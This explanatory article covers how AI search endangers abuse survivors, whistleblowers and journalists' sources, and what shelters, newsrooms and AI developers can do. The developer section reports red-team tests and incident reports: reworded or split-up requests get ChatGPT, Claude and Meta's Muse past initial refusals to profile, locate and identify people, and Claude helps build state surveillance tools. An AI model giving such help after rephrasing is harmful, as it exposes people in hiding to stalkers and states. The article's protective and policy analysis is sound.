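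US federal rules let shelters choose whether to keep their addresses secret. The Texas Council on Family Violence quotes a rule that protects the address of a funded shelter that keeps it confidential, unless the people who run the shelter authorize its release in writing. In *Should Shelter Locations Be Made Public*, Barbara Paradiso, who directs a centre on domestic violence in Denver, says some shelters' addresses were already public in the 1990s but most still are not. Nobody counts how many shelters have switched from secret to public addresses.

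Those who favour open shelters argue that secrecy does harm. Residents may have to cut off friends, leave jobs and get out of taxis several streets away with their children and shopping. Goodman and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of survivors entering a shelter wanted closer contact with friends and family who could help. When they left, 67% felt distant or cut off from them. Some residents find the isolation so hard that they leave early and go back to the abuser, so secrecy can put them in danger.

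Goodman and colleagues interviewed 16 leaders of these shelters in 11 American states. Nine of the shelters published their addresses, and four had stopped hiding theirs without publishing them. The leaders reported that noticeably fewer former partners had turned up since the address became public. They credited cameras, neighbours who kept watch, and "no trespassing" signs, which let them have an abuser's car towed but would draw attention to a secret shelter.

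This is encouraging but weak evidence. The leaders were judging a policy they ran, and the study has no count of incidents before and after the change. Four of the researchers had worked in shelters and hoped that openness would help, although they deliberately asked about drawbacks. The team also looked for shelters that were open about their location at the time, so it could have missed one that had disclosed its address, been attacked and made the address secret again.

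A shelter in Colorado's Vail Valley moved to a public site in 2021. Its chief executive said in KFF Health News' *Domestic Violence Shelters Move Out of Hiding* that it had had no serious incidents and that stalking had not increased. This does not prove that the public site is safe, because serious attacks are rare. A shelter with a 5% chance of a serious attack each year would still have an 86% chance of going three years without one.

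Many people in the field have disagreed with making shelter locations public. Goodman and colleagues cite a survey of 97 directors in North Carolina, published in 2013, in which 78% agreed that shelters help clients best when most of the community does not know where they are. Sara Young, who once stayed in a hidden shelter in Bozeman, Montana, told KFF Health News that she had felt safe because her former partner could not see the address, but that she would have gone to a public shelter anyway because she was desperate.

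Security at the door protects people inside the building, but an abuser who knows the address can still wait down the road and follow a resident to work, to her children's school or, months later, to her new home. This matters most for the few residents whose abusers are hunting them.

The shelter in Bozeman has since moved to a new campus that deals with part of this problem. Its offices and services are public, but only staff and residents may enter the housing, which is a short walk away behind a gate. Its cameras can flag the number plates of known abusers, using the same technology that some police officers have misused. Safe Horizon, a victims' organization in New York, hopes to keep emergency housing confidential and to let people in longer-term housing decide whether to have visitors.

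Organizations can also house survivors in separate flats. Zander (2025), in *Some domestic violence shelters say there are benefits to disclosing their locations*, describes a survivor near Aspen, Colorado, whom a local organization moved into a flat at a confidential location within 24 hours. Far fewer people need to know about one flat than about a building with 61 beds. But the flat has fewer cameras and fewer neighbours who know to watch for trouble, so it depends more on secrecy.

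Cheap AI searches strengthen the case for making a large shelter's address public if it has already leaked, since staff would be relying on a secret that an abuser could uncover more easily. They do not weaken the case for hiding an individual's home. The best arrangement is probably a shelter with a public address and a confidential option for residents at high risk, though nobody has compared public and confidential shelters using incident records.

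### What shelters and survivors can do

NNEDV advises confidential shelters to start by giving the address to fewer people. It recommends a P.O. box or an office address for post, and a nearby drop-off point for taxis. Staff should keep the address out of emails and treat junk mail as a sign that the address has got into a commercial database. They should regularly search for the shelter's name and address in several search engines, ask websites to remove what they find, and check again later, because a directory may restore the listing at its next update.

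Survivors usually need to deal with their devices first. Refuge has a specialist team that helps them secure phones, accounts and smart devices. Devices left behind need securing too. Mina no longer had her watch, but it was still connected to her accounts. Children's tablets, game consoles and toys also need checking. A survivor who suspects stalkerware should ask for help on a device the abuser has never handled, or he may read the request.

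Asking a chatbot for help can also expose an address. Wong (2026), in a presentation for Tech Safety Canada, tells advocates to explain that AI is not confidential support and to encourage survivors to use only generic prompts. A survivor who asks which bus goes to the shelter from her new job has given the address to the chatbot's provider. If the abuser still knows her password, he can read it too.

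The tests of AI tools suggest some further measures for shelters. Nobody seems to have measured how well they work.

Photo rules could cover the places and objects in a picture as well as the people. Residents could avoid posting views from windows, school badges, local shops and the shelter's own rooms, and wait until they have left before posting pictures of a day out. Relatives need the same advice, and the shelter's fundraising pictures should follow the same rules. But many residents of secret shelters disliked the rules more than anything else about them. A shelter has good reason to enforce a rule that protects other residents, and should leave the rest to each survivor.

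A shelter could sign the lease and hold the water, electricity and internet accounts in its own name, so that the resident's name does not appear in those records. The shelter's name can be revealing, though, so a plain company name would be safer than one that mentions women or refuge. The resident will eventually need a lease and credit record of her own, and she should enrol in an address confidentiality programme before signing that lease.

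A trained advocate could offer each survivor an exposure check, a search for what an abuser could find. The survivor should decide whether to have one, what it covers and who sees the results, because the search may turn up a relationship or an old account that she has not mentioned to staff. The search should start from what the abuser already knows, including the relatives he would look up first. Staff, like police checking a future undercover officer, should avoid uploading faces to a commercial search service. They could often learn enough from relatives' public posts and the school's website. If they use an AI agent, they should treat an empty result with caution, since another agent may find more, and they should delete the results when the survivor has finished with them.

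Relocation plans usually start with a safe place to live, but schools and work may do more to narrow an abuser's search. Suppose a survivor is a dental nurse and her son needs a school for deaf children. Her abuser could make a short list of towns from the schools alone. Her job would be harder to trace in a large city with many dental practices than in a small town, but he could still find her through the school. Before she enrols her son, an advocate could agree with the school on who may collect him and ask staff to keep him out of published pictures and team lists.

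Her job needs the same planning. Some professions publish a register of members, and many employers put staff pictures on their websites. She could ask the practice to keep her picture and surname off its website, and she could find out what the register would show before she starts. Giving up dental nursing would remove that clue, but she could lose the income she needs to stay away from him.

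## Can journalists and whistleblower channels still protect a source?

An organization investigating a leak controls the computers, printers, doors and email accounts its staff use, so it can often start with a short list of people who had access to the leaked material.

In May 2017, Reality Winner, a contractor working for the U.S. National Security Agency, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to The Intercept without her name. The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) maintained that the site did not know who had sent it. But the site had given the agency a copy while preparing its story. According to Garrick's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017), the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. An audit showed that six people had printed it, and only Winner had used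 her desk computer to email The Intercept. FBI agents questioned her at home two days after the agency alerted them, and she admitted sending the report. A judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison, according to the Justice Department.

In the emails, which had nothing to do with the leak, Winner had asked for a podcast transcript, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. If one of the other five had asked for it instead, that person would probably have become the main suspect.

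### The records a source leaves

A source usually has to copy material, contact a reporter or regulator and hand the material over before someone writes it up, and every step can leave evidence.

Copying a document leaves some of the best evidence of a leak because the employer controls the equipment. In January 2026 the FBI arrested Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, an IT specialist for a government contractor. A grand jury later indicted him on charges including five counts of passing classified information to a journalist, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, alleges that Perez-Lugones pasted screenshots of a secret report into an untitled Word document and printed it, so the print log showed only a harmless file name. But his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages. The Intercept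 reported in *FBI’s Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) that several commercial products let administrators do this, and that employees may not know.

A source who avoids the printer still leaves other records. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor who worked with the CIA, and accused him of passing details of five classified reports to the journalist Aída Chávez. According to *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026), the FBI alleges that he read the reports, went to his car, where he had left his phone, and called her with his notes. The times came from database logs and building access records. Phone records showed more than 800 calls or attempted calls between them that year, but investigators say the two were in a relationship, so many of the calls may have had nothing to do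 with leaks.

Reading the resulting articles at work also left a trail. At most six people had opened Chávez's newsletter from the facility, and investigators found only one who had viewed all five reports and all five articles, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). In sample advice for newsrooms to publish, SecureDrop's *Landing Page* warns that regularly checking a publication's website can mark someone as a source. Brinksman has not been convicted, and a judge released him on bail in late October, according to Gosztola's *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (2026).

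Encryption protects messages on their way between two phones, but not on the phones themselves. Perez-Lugones and the *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with messages set to disappear after a day. The setting seems to have deleted their older messages. But Perez-Lugones unlocked his phone for the agents who stopped him, and the latest messages and files were still on it.

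Agents then searched Natanson's home and took her phone and two laptops, among other things. She had written about developing more than 1,000 government sources, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out that the devices could identify people with no connection to the case. Natanson had kept names out of her notes and stored them on an encrypted drive, but she had also asked sources to send a picture of their government ID. Checking ID is a sensible way to catch impostors, but a reporter who does it on a video call has no picture for agents to seize. The warrant also let agents use her fingers or face to unlock devices, but that would not have worked on a device that accepted only a passcode.

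The published stories provide more evidence. One *Post* article quoted three of the four bullet points at the end of a report, omitting the one that was illegible in Perez-Lugones's cropped screenshot. Johnson also lists when Perez-Lugones printed or opened each of five reports, and the related articles appeared one to six days later.

Investigators can also ask phone and internet companies for records. In July 2026 the government admitted legal errors and withdrew subpoenas that would have made three *New York Times* reporters testify about their sources (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*, 2026). It had also sought call and text records (Deese, *Trump defends New York Times subpoenas as judge seeks internal DOJ communications*, 2026). In another case, a federal agent asked Google to identify everyone who had subscribed to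 or viewed the YouTube channels of two journalists and a third man. A judge rejected the request, citing a lack of evidence and prosecutors' failure to mention the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that limits seizures of journalists' materials (Spokesman-Recorder, *Federal Judge Rejects Trump DOJ Search Warrants Targeting Don Lemon*, 2026). The Freedom of the Press Foundation complained that the application to search Natanson's home had not mentioned that law either.

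None of the evidence in these cases required AI. Nearly all of it came from logs, printers, cameras and phones, so disguising a text would not have saved any of the three accused.

### Forty people with access

AI matters more when the logs leave several suspects. Suppose an engineering company obtains a copy of an anonymous three-page complaint to a regulator about faked safety tests. Forty employees had opened the test file, and the company has years of email from each of them.

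The complaint describes a meeting that 12 of the 40 attended. It also mentions a habit at a plant that has since closed, where 20 of the 40 once worked, including six of the 12 who attended the meeting. The company then runs software that compares the complaint's writing style with each person's emails. Assume the software flags the true author 80% of the time and any other person 10% of the time.

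| What the company checks | People who still fit | Innocent people among them | Chance that a given one is the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the test file | 40 | 39 | 2.5% |
| Attended the meeting | 12 | 11 | 8% |
| Worked at the closed plant | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| Software flags their style | 1.3 on average | 0.5 on average | about 62% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how weak clues add up in a small group. Style alone would flag an average of 4.7 of the 40 people, and a flagged person would have only about a 17% chance of being the author.

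The final 62% is also far from proof. More than a third of the people flagged at the end would not be the source, and that share could be higher in practice because a formal complaint is a different kind of writing from routine email. The source might also not be among the 40, for example if they saw the file over a colleague's shoulder. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, the share of flagged people who are the source falls to about 55%. A manager choosing whose contract to renew might still act on this evidence, although a court would want much better.

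Writing style is a greater danger to a whistleblower who writes a complaint than to a journalist's source, because the reporter writes the story. Content endangers both, and AI makes it much cheaper for a company to search its email for matching content. If each of the 40 people sent and received 5,000 emails a year for five years, averaging 150 words, the company would hold 150 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 10,000 hours to read them. At a dollar per million tokens, a language model could do it for about $200, looking for anyone who had once mentioned the same meeting or grievance, or used the same odd phrase.

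At least one employer reportedly uses AI to look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information, which cites one person familiar with the matter. According to that report, OpenAI's security team gives news articles to an internal version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and email. The tool suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them. It isn't publicly known whether it has caught anyone. The danger that AI email searches pose to whistleblowers is therefore still an inference, although a company with such a tool could search its own records without a warrant.

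### Chatbot and search histories

On 24 September 2026 SecureDrop, an open-source system that newsrooms use to receive documents anonymously, changed the advice it asks them to give sources. SecureDrop's *Warning sources against using AI chatbots* tells people preparing to contact a newsroom not to use chatbots, or search engines while logged in, because "your prompt and search histories may be used against you". The advice covers research as well as drafting. A source who asks a chatbot whether a document is evidence of fraud leaves a record of their interest in it, perhaps weeks before any story appears.

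Prosecutors have already used such records in other kinds of cases. In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. As evidence of his state of mind, they cited a question he had typed into ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire, and a picture of a burning forest he had asked it to make months earlier. Prosecutors would want the same kind of evidence from a leaker's history.

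A second case bears more directly on whistleblowers, who often need legal advice. Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of fraud, had used Claude to write up possible defenses and sent the results to his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents on devices they seized. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that legal privilege did not protect them, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. The same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her work with ChatGPT, so the law is unsettled. A whistleblower would be safer first asking a lawyer whether to use a chatbot at all.

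Deleting a chatbot conversation may not protect a source. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright suit brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that lasted until September. In January 2026, another judge upheld an order that OpenAI give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. People may also read chats without a lawsuit. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. None of these cases involved a journalist's source, so the risk to sources is an inference, but a fairly strong one.

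An employee who uses a chatbot through a company account faces a more direct risk, because the employer may be able to read the chat history.

### Four ways to report

Some channels protect a source by never learning the name. Others know the name, and the law restricts what they may do with it.

| Channel | Who learns the name | Protection by technique | Protection by law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
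| Newsroom's encrypted drop box | Nobody, unless the source gives it | Hides the source's internet address | Press laws, which vary by place | Records at work; details in the documents |
| Anonymous two-way hotline | Nobody, unless the source gives it | Lets the source reply without a name | Bans on retaliation, where they apply | Answers to follow-up questions |
| Lawyer | The lawyer | Puts the lawyer between source and recipient | Legal privilege | Details in the report; cost |
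| Regulator | Officials, unless the report is anonymous | Usually little | Confidentiality duties and bans on retaliation | Disclosure in court; suspicion at work |

To use SecureDrop, a source installs Tor Browser, which hides where a connection comes from, and uploads files to a server the newsroom controls. The source receives a codename for returning to check messages. SecureDrop advises sources not to use an employer's network or devices, or their home internet. It also warns that files can contain hidden data about the computer and person that made them. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha* describes a planned protocol that needs no accounts and leaves less information on the server. But SecureDrop cannot change the employer's record of who opened a file.

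A two-way hotline works similarly, usually through an outside company. The employee gets a case number and a password and can log back in to answer questions. That makes an anonymous complaint much easier to investigate, but each answer may reduce the number of people who could have made it. If an investigator asks which shift the employee was working, an honest answer could cut 40 suspects to 13. A good operator would explain that risk and let the employee decline to answer.

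Whistleblower hotlines also depend on organizations not trying to identify the people who use them. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to find the author of an anonymous letter about a senior executive he had recruited. They failed, and in 2018 British regulators fined him £642,430. Staff with a large email archive and a current language model would have a better chance of finding the author. Companies could reduce this risk by forbidding such searches and barring anyone named in a complaint from choosing who investigates it.

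A lawyer can pass on a report without naming the client and can remove identifying details. In the United States, someone who wants to stay anonymous while seeking a financial award from the Securities and Exchange Commission must act through a lawyer, and must reveal their identity to the agency before it pays. Attorney-client privilege protects what the client and lawyer tell each other, but it doesn't stop the employer from working out who could have known what the report contains.

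The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to provide a reporting channel, and only authorized staff may learn a reporter's identity without the reporter's consent. Authorities may reveal the reporter's identity when the law requires this for an investigation or court case, but they must normally warn the reporter first. Member states decide whether organizations must accept anonymous reports. The directive also protects people from retaliation if they report anonymously and are later identified.

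American rules are more fragmented. Public companies must let staff report accounting concerns anonymously, and the SEC must keep confidential any information that could reasonably identify a whistleblower, with exceptions such as court proceedings. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act's anti-retaliation provision covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect an employee who goes straight to a newspaper. Federal workers have separate protections, but a ProPublica reporter quoted by the Freedom of the Press Foundation said that many of their routes for challenging retaliation "have been shut down".

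Someone whose complaint falls within a regulator's powers often has good reason to submit it anonymously through a lawyer. They can also call the lawyer if their employer correctly guesses who sent it.

### Changing how the story is told

Reporters can paraphrase documents instead of printing them. If The Intercept had described Winner's report to the agency without supplying a copy, investigators would not have seen the creases. They could still have looked up everyone who opened the report, probably a longer list than the six who printed it. Paraphrasing also defeats hidden markings. Elon Musk has described catching a leaker at Tesla by sending staff emails that looked identical but had different patterns of one or two spaces between sentences. Six gaps allow 64 patterns, enough to give each of 40 people a different one.

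But paraphrasing would not have hidden which bullet point was missing from Perez-Lugones's screenshot if the article had still covered only the other three. It also prevents readers from checking the document themselves and makes a denial easier. A newsroom could retype and publish the few passages that matter most, after checking with the source that other people received the same wording.

Removing details can help more when a reporter knows which ones are rare. In the example of the 40 employees, leaving out the meeting would increase the number who fit the content from six to 20. Style software would then flag an average of 2.7 people, and the chance that a flagged person was the author would fall from about 62% to 30%. Only the source is likely to know how many people attended, so reporters and hotline staff should ask who else knows each fact before they use it. As with rewriting tools,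 the most identifying detail may also be the one an inspector needs.

Delaying publication weakens evidence based on timing. When an article appears the day after someone opens a report, as Johnson alleges happened twice, investigators have a strong lead. Waiting a month makes the timing less suspicious and may give more people time to open the report. But logs can last for years, and perhaps nobody else will open the report before publication. Delay is also hard to justify when the story concerns a danger that is still hurting people.

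A source is harder to identify when more people have access, but repeated leaks quickly undo that protection. Suppose 400 employees can open a company's reports and 40 open any given one. If each person's choices are independent, then after two leaks about four people besides the source will have opened both reports, and after three leaks fewer than one, on average, will have opened them all. If 200 people open each report, about 100 others will have opened both reports after two leaks, and about 12 will have opened all five after five leaks. Colleagues on the same team open many of the same reports, so real lists of suspects would shrink more slowly. A reporter can protect a regular source by waiting for material that many people have seen, or by finding a second source for some stories.

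Organizations could also widen access, for instance by letting all staff read safety reports. This would make a whistleblower harder to single out and might bring problems to managers sooner. It makes no sense for medical records or informants' names, because wider access would put other protected people at risk.

When these protections fail, the remaining one is retaliation law. Under the EU directive, if a whistleblower shows that they reported and then suffered harm such as dismissal, the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds. This helps the whistleblower because the employer holds most of the evidence about its motives. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in certain circumstances, such as when earlier reports brought no adequate response or there is an imminent danger to the public. It leaves national rules on classified information in place.

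The US Espionage Act, used against Winner, Perez-Lugones and Brinksman, makes no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Anonymity is the main protection for a source who could be charged under it, and a source who is identified can go to prison. An employee protected by civil whistleblower laws may win compensation, usually after months or years without the job. A colleague whom the employer mistook for the source and dismissed may have a harder case, because many of these laws were written for people who did make a report.

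## What can AI developers do to prevent de-anonymization?

An abuser or employer who searches with ChatGPT or Claude depends on a company that can set rules, train its models to refuse and close accounts. The company also decides which search tools its models can use, who gets new features and what data to publish.

All of these measures also hinder people with good reasons to search. A reporter checking a tip, a detective looking for a missing child, and a survivor checking whether her address is online may type much the same request as a stalker. The entries in this table are mostly inferences.

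| Measure | Whom it stops | Who gets past it | Whom else it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Businesses that honour their contracts | Anyone willing to break the rules | Newsrooms and shelters that read them strictly |
| Refusals | Casual seekers who state their purpose | Persistent seekers | Survivors checking their own exposure |
| Account monitoring | Organizations that search again and again | Someone who searches once | Users whose private conversations get reviewed |
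| Limits on tools and search | Most users of that service | People with other search tools | Reporters, and people looking for lost relatives |
| Staged access | The general public | Approved users who abuse their access | People who cannot safely prove who they are |
| Tests before publishing data | Seekers who would have used that dataset | Seekers with later, better models | Researchers who want the full text |

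### What the companies' rules prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its models, including the customers of businesses that build on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the policy bans surveillance and profiling without consent. Anthropic's guidance on agents specifically bars users from having an agent track people's online activity or movements without notice or consent, build profiles around sensitive traits or personal circumstances, or use face-recognition software or websites. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* says the company continues to restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring in police work.

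OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid users to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute people's private or sensitive information without authorization. They also ban face-recognition databases built without consent. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allows exceptions where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. Antipov reports that Meta's terms prohibit using its AI services to violate privacy or conduct surveillance.

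All four companies prohibit covert surveillance, but it is less clear how their rules apply to a single search. Someone who asks for an old classmate's address wants personal information without the classmate's consent, but most people would see nothing wrong with that. Read literally, Anthropic's guidance would also stop a shelter from having an agent run a face search at a resident's request. Google's exception leaves more room for newspaper investigations, but Google decides which ones qualify.

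### How often a model refuses

Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent 110 surveillance requests to the free ChatGPT website without logging in (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026). Half were in plain language, and half used wording meant to get around the model's safeguards. Hussain read every reply and judged whether it gave substantive help.

| Category | Requests | Replies with substantive help |
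|---|---|---|
| Systems combining several kinds of surveillance | 12 | 91.7% |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 15 | 80.0% |
| Profiling, locating or naming individuals | 17 | 70.6% |
| Inferring private traits, such as health | 16 | 68.8% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 64.7% |
| Planning automated surveillance ("agentic") | 15 | 53.3% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44.4% |

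ChatGPT helped with 73 of the 110 requests, including 33 of the 55 in plain language. The third category, which included inferring home addresses and identifying the owners of anonymous accounts, is the closest to de-anonymization.

The 53.3% for agentic requests means that ChatGPT gave useful guidance for 8 of 15 requests to plan systems that would collect data, score people and raise alerts with little human involvement. ChatGPT only wrote about these systems, so no agent ran and nobody was found. It gave useful guidance for two of the seven plain requests and six of the eight that used evasive wording, so a different mix would have produced a different percentage.

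Hussain developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT and warns that the rates apply only to this set of requests. Some requests were for things that companies sell openly, such as a large face-recognition camera system. One person judged the replies, and the study did not check whether the advice worked or was just as easy to find through a web search. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT often answered surveillance requests as ordinary technical tasks, but weak evidence about how much it would help a stalker.

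A few replies declined the request and then supplied code for a narrower version of it. Two automated graders that other researchers use scored these replies as harmless or nearly so. A developer that relies on such graders could therefore overestimate how well its refusals work.

Refusals work best when the request is easy to recognize. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4V model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photographs. De-anonymization from text is harder to recognize because, as Lermen and colleagues pointed out, each step is an everyday task.

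A stricter model would also refuse more legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a private person's home address, and 100 of them are stalkers. If the model cannot tell them apart and refuses 80% of the requests, it will refuse 80 stalkers and 7,920 other people. Most of those other people would lose some time, but a stalker who got a survivor's address could kill her, so refusing such requests by default seems reasonable. The chatbot could still explain to a survivor how to check data brokers for her own records and ask for their removal, without running the search itself.

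Developers could also measure how well their models find people, which refusal tests don't show. Anthropic said in its September report that it has built new evaluations of military targeting skills, including using fragments of information to locate people, and that its models are making consistent progress on these simulated tasks. The evaluations concern military intelligence, so it is unknown how far the results apply to finding a survivor or a witness. A system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, could report the model's precision and recall in finding volunteers who had agreed to be sought.

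### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's report describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. State-aligned groups, contractors and commercial spyware vendors had used Claude to build or run them.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What Claude produced | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese effort to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria | Covert interrogation; fake personas on a large scale | Profiles of vulnerable people; messages in Syrian Arabic | Banned the accounts |
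| Surveillance by Chinese police and state security bodies | At first, a weekly report on suppressing unrest | Guidance naming 10 private citizens to control; daily briefings on dissidents abroad | Banned the accounts |
| Two Iranian security units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Tools for identifying the owners of phone numbers and messaging accounts | Banned 16 accounts |
| A platform for Mali's intelligence service | No refusal reported | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Banned the account, but the platform kept running |

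These are documented cases of AI helping states watch and identify people, but none is known to have led to an attack on someone in hiding. Anthropic says it has only low confidence that the actor in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The Syrian case most closely resembles the dangers that witnesses and survivors face. The operator took messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to build profiles of people with money troubles, broken families or doubts about their cause. The operator also identified people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese authorities could threaten. Claude wrote messages to possible informants and translated their replies as they came in, which let someone who spoke no Arabic keep up the conversations for days.

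Claude tended to refuse requests that stated a harmful purpose but help with the underlying software or analysis. In the Chinese police case, it refused a request, then complied after further prompting. In an Iranian malware case, it refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and said it was using the findings in new safeguards and training.

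None of the surveillance operations used the company's strongest models, so keeping those out of reach would not have prevented them.

Account monitoring works best against people who misuse a model repeatedly. One Chinese office used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month, a pattern that a reviewer can recognize. An abuser may need only one search, which is harder to detect. Anthropic's report describes no private stalkers, but Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so the report is weak evidence of how many stalkers use Claude.

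People who lose their accounts can also open new ones. The operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and users in Iran got around Anthropic's regional block with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location.

### What the Citizen Lab researchers asked for

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, who work with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies digital attacks on activists and journalists, replied to the report in October in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). They want AI companies to treat transnational repression, a government's efforts to silence its critics abroad, as a separate threat category and to act in three areas, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary on the site anoni.net.

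First, developers can disclose misuse and notify the people it targets. Anthropic said it shared information with industry partners and authorities where appropriate. Google and Apple already notify their own users of state-backed attacks, but the target of a search on Claude may never have used Claude. The researchers therefore recommend that companies warn whole communities under surveillance, in languages and formats they understand.

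Companies could warn people through a Uyghur association, but an abuse survivor has no comparable group through which a company could reach her. Her abuser might also read a warning sent to her old email address, and any details about the search's progress could help him find her. Companies would do better to send individual warnings through an advocate or police contact whom the person already trusts.

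The second area is detection, where the researchers propose flagging accounts that combine social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of people's vulnerabilities and guesses about their politics. Searching for words such as "dissident" would miss anyone who avoided them. Hussain's results support the researchers' approach, because ChatGPT was most likely to help with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. Reporters investigating war crimes may also combine social media with geolocation, so a person should review flagged accounts before any ban. Reporters would have less reason to look for people in debt whom they could pressure.

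Third, developers can preserve evidence. If a company bans an account and deletes the records, a target may lose the only proof of who was looking for them. But stored conversations can expose sources and survivors, as the chat logs in court cases have shown. A company could limit this risk by keeping records only from accounts it had banned for surveillance, deleting them after a fixed period, and letting few staff open them.

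*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November. The researchers credit Anthropic for publishing so much detail. They add that other companies may face similar operations, but that without standardized reporting, outsiders lack the information to assess this.

### Muse and the reach of search

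Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails and book travel, on 8 September 2026. Antipov describes a two-day test in which journalists asked Muse to find members of groups including undocumented immigrants, Iranian dissidents, immigration officers, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them.

Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts for each request and sometimes added a person's full name or employer from the web. It named one person whom news reports had kept anonymous for fear of persecution. It also linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person. It sometimes refused a request, then complied when the journalists repeated or slightly changed it.

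Antipov gives no error rate, so it isn't clear how many of the accounts belonged to the groups. A wrong answer could also put someone at risk, for instance by labelling a citizen as an undocumented immigrant. Antipov doesn't report that anyone had used Muse to harm a person it found.

The test matters mainly because Muse can search Facebook and Instagram posts. Other companies' assistants have no comparable access, because Meta offers no general tool for searching those posts. This access probably makes a large difference, because the agents that Wen and Li tested struggled mainly to get the right name to appear in their search results at all.

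Meta runs each user's Muse agent in a separate virtual machine, and a second agent asks for permission before sensitive actions. These safeguards mainly protect the person using Muse, and the people whose posts it searches have no say in the search.

Meta could limit Muse to posts by the user's own contacts, or stop it from compiling lists of people by sensitive traits. These limits would work even if the model failed to refuse a harmful request, because it would never receive the data. They would also hinder a patient looking for others with the same rare disease, or a researcher studying public debate. Leaving groups, pages and public figures searchable would preserve many of those uses.

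In July 2026, Meta let users make AI images from the photographs on any public Instagram account, then removed the feature three days later, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026). The feature was on by default, so account holders had to opt out to keep their photographs from being used. A trial with volunteers might have revealed the problem before the feature reached everyone.

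### Who should get the stronger tools?

Staged access means offering a powerful tool to a small group first and widening access as the developer learns how people use it. A company could offer person-finding features only to newsrooms, missing-child investigators and domestic-violence advocates, who would have to log their searches. Approved users could still misuse the tool. The police officers who tracked former partners through number plate cameras all had authorized access, but the logs exposed some of them.

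Checking users' identities can also put them at risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that from 8 July Anthropic could require some users to submit government identification and a selfie. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return, but a whistleblower who passes one has tied every later conversation to a legal name, and a witness with a new identity would be giving a company a photo of their face linked to that identity. Companies should therefore ask for identification only for high-risk features and leave ordinary help available without it.

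### Would a do-not-find list work?

Developers could keep a list of protected people and have their models refuse to search for anyone on it. Shelters and witness protection programmes would submit the names, and every major AI company could use the same list.

A list of people whom AI systems should refuse to search for would be a target, since it would reveal who was in hiding to anyone who stole it, bribed an employee or obtained a court order. A protected witness's entry would need their new name, which hardly anyone outside the programme should know. Listing only a name would also block searches for everyone who shared it, but adding a birth date, town or photograph to tell them apart would make a leak more dangerous.

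Scrambling the names would not help much, because someone who obtained both the scrambled list and the scrambling method could scramble every name in a phone book and look for matches.

Even if a list of people whom a chatbot won't search for were perfectly secure, the chatbot's refusals would reveal who was on it. Suppose a gang asks a chatbot about 100 recruits, one of whom is an undercover officer on the list. If one in 1,000 other people is also listed, the chatbot would refuse to search for the officer and probably nobody else. Any recruit it refused to search for would have about a 91% chance of being the officer. If 30% of the population had joined the list, that chance would fall to about 3%, but the list would then be close to a general rule against finding private people.

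A general rule is better than a list of protected people. If a model withholds every private person's home address, a refusal reveals nothing about any one of them, and nobody has to compile the list.

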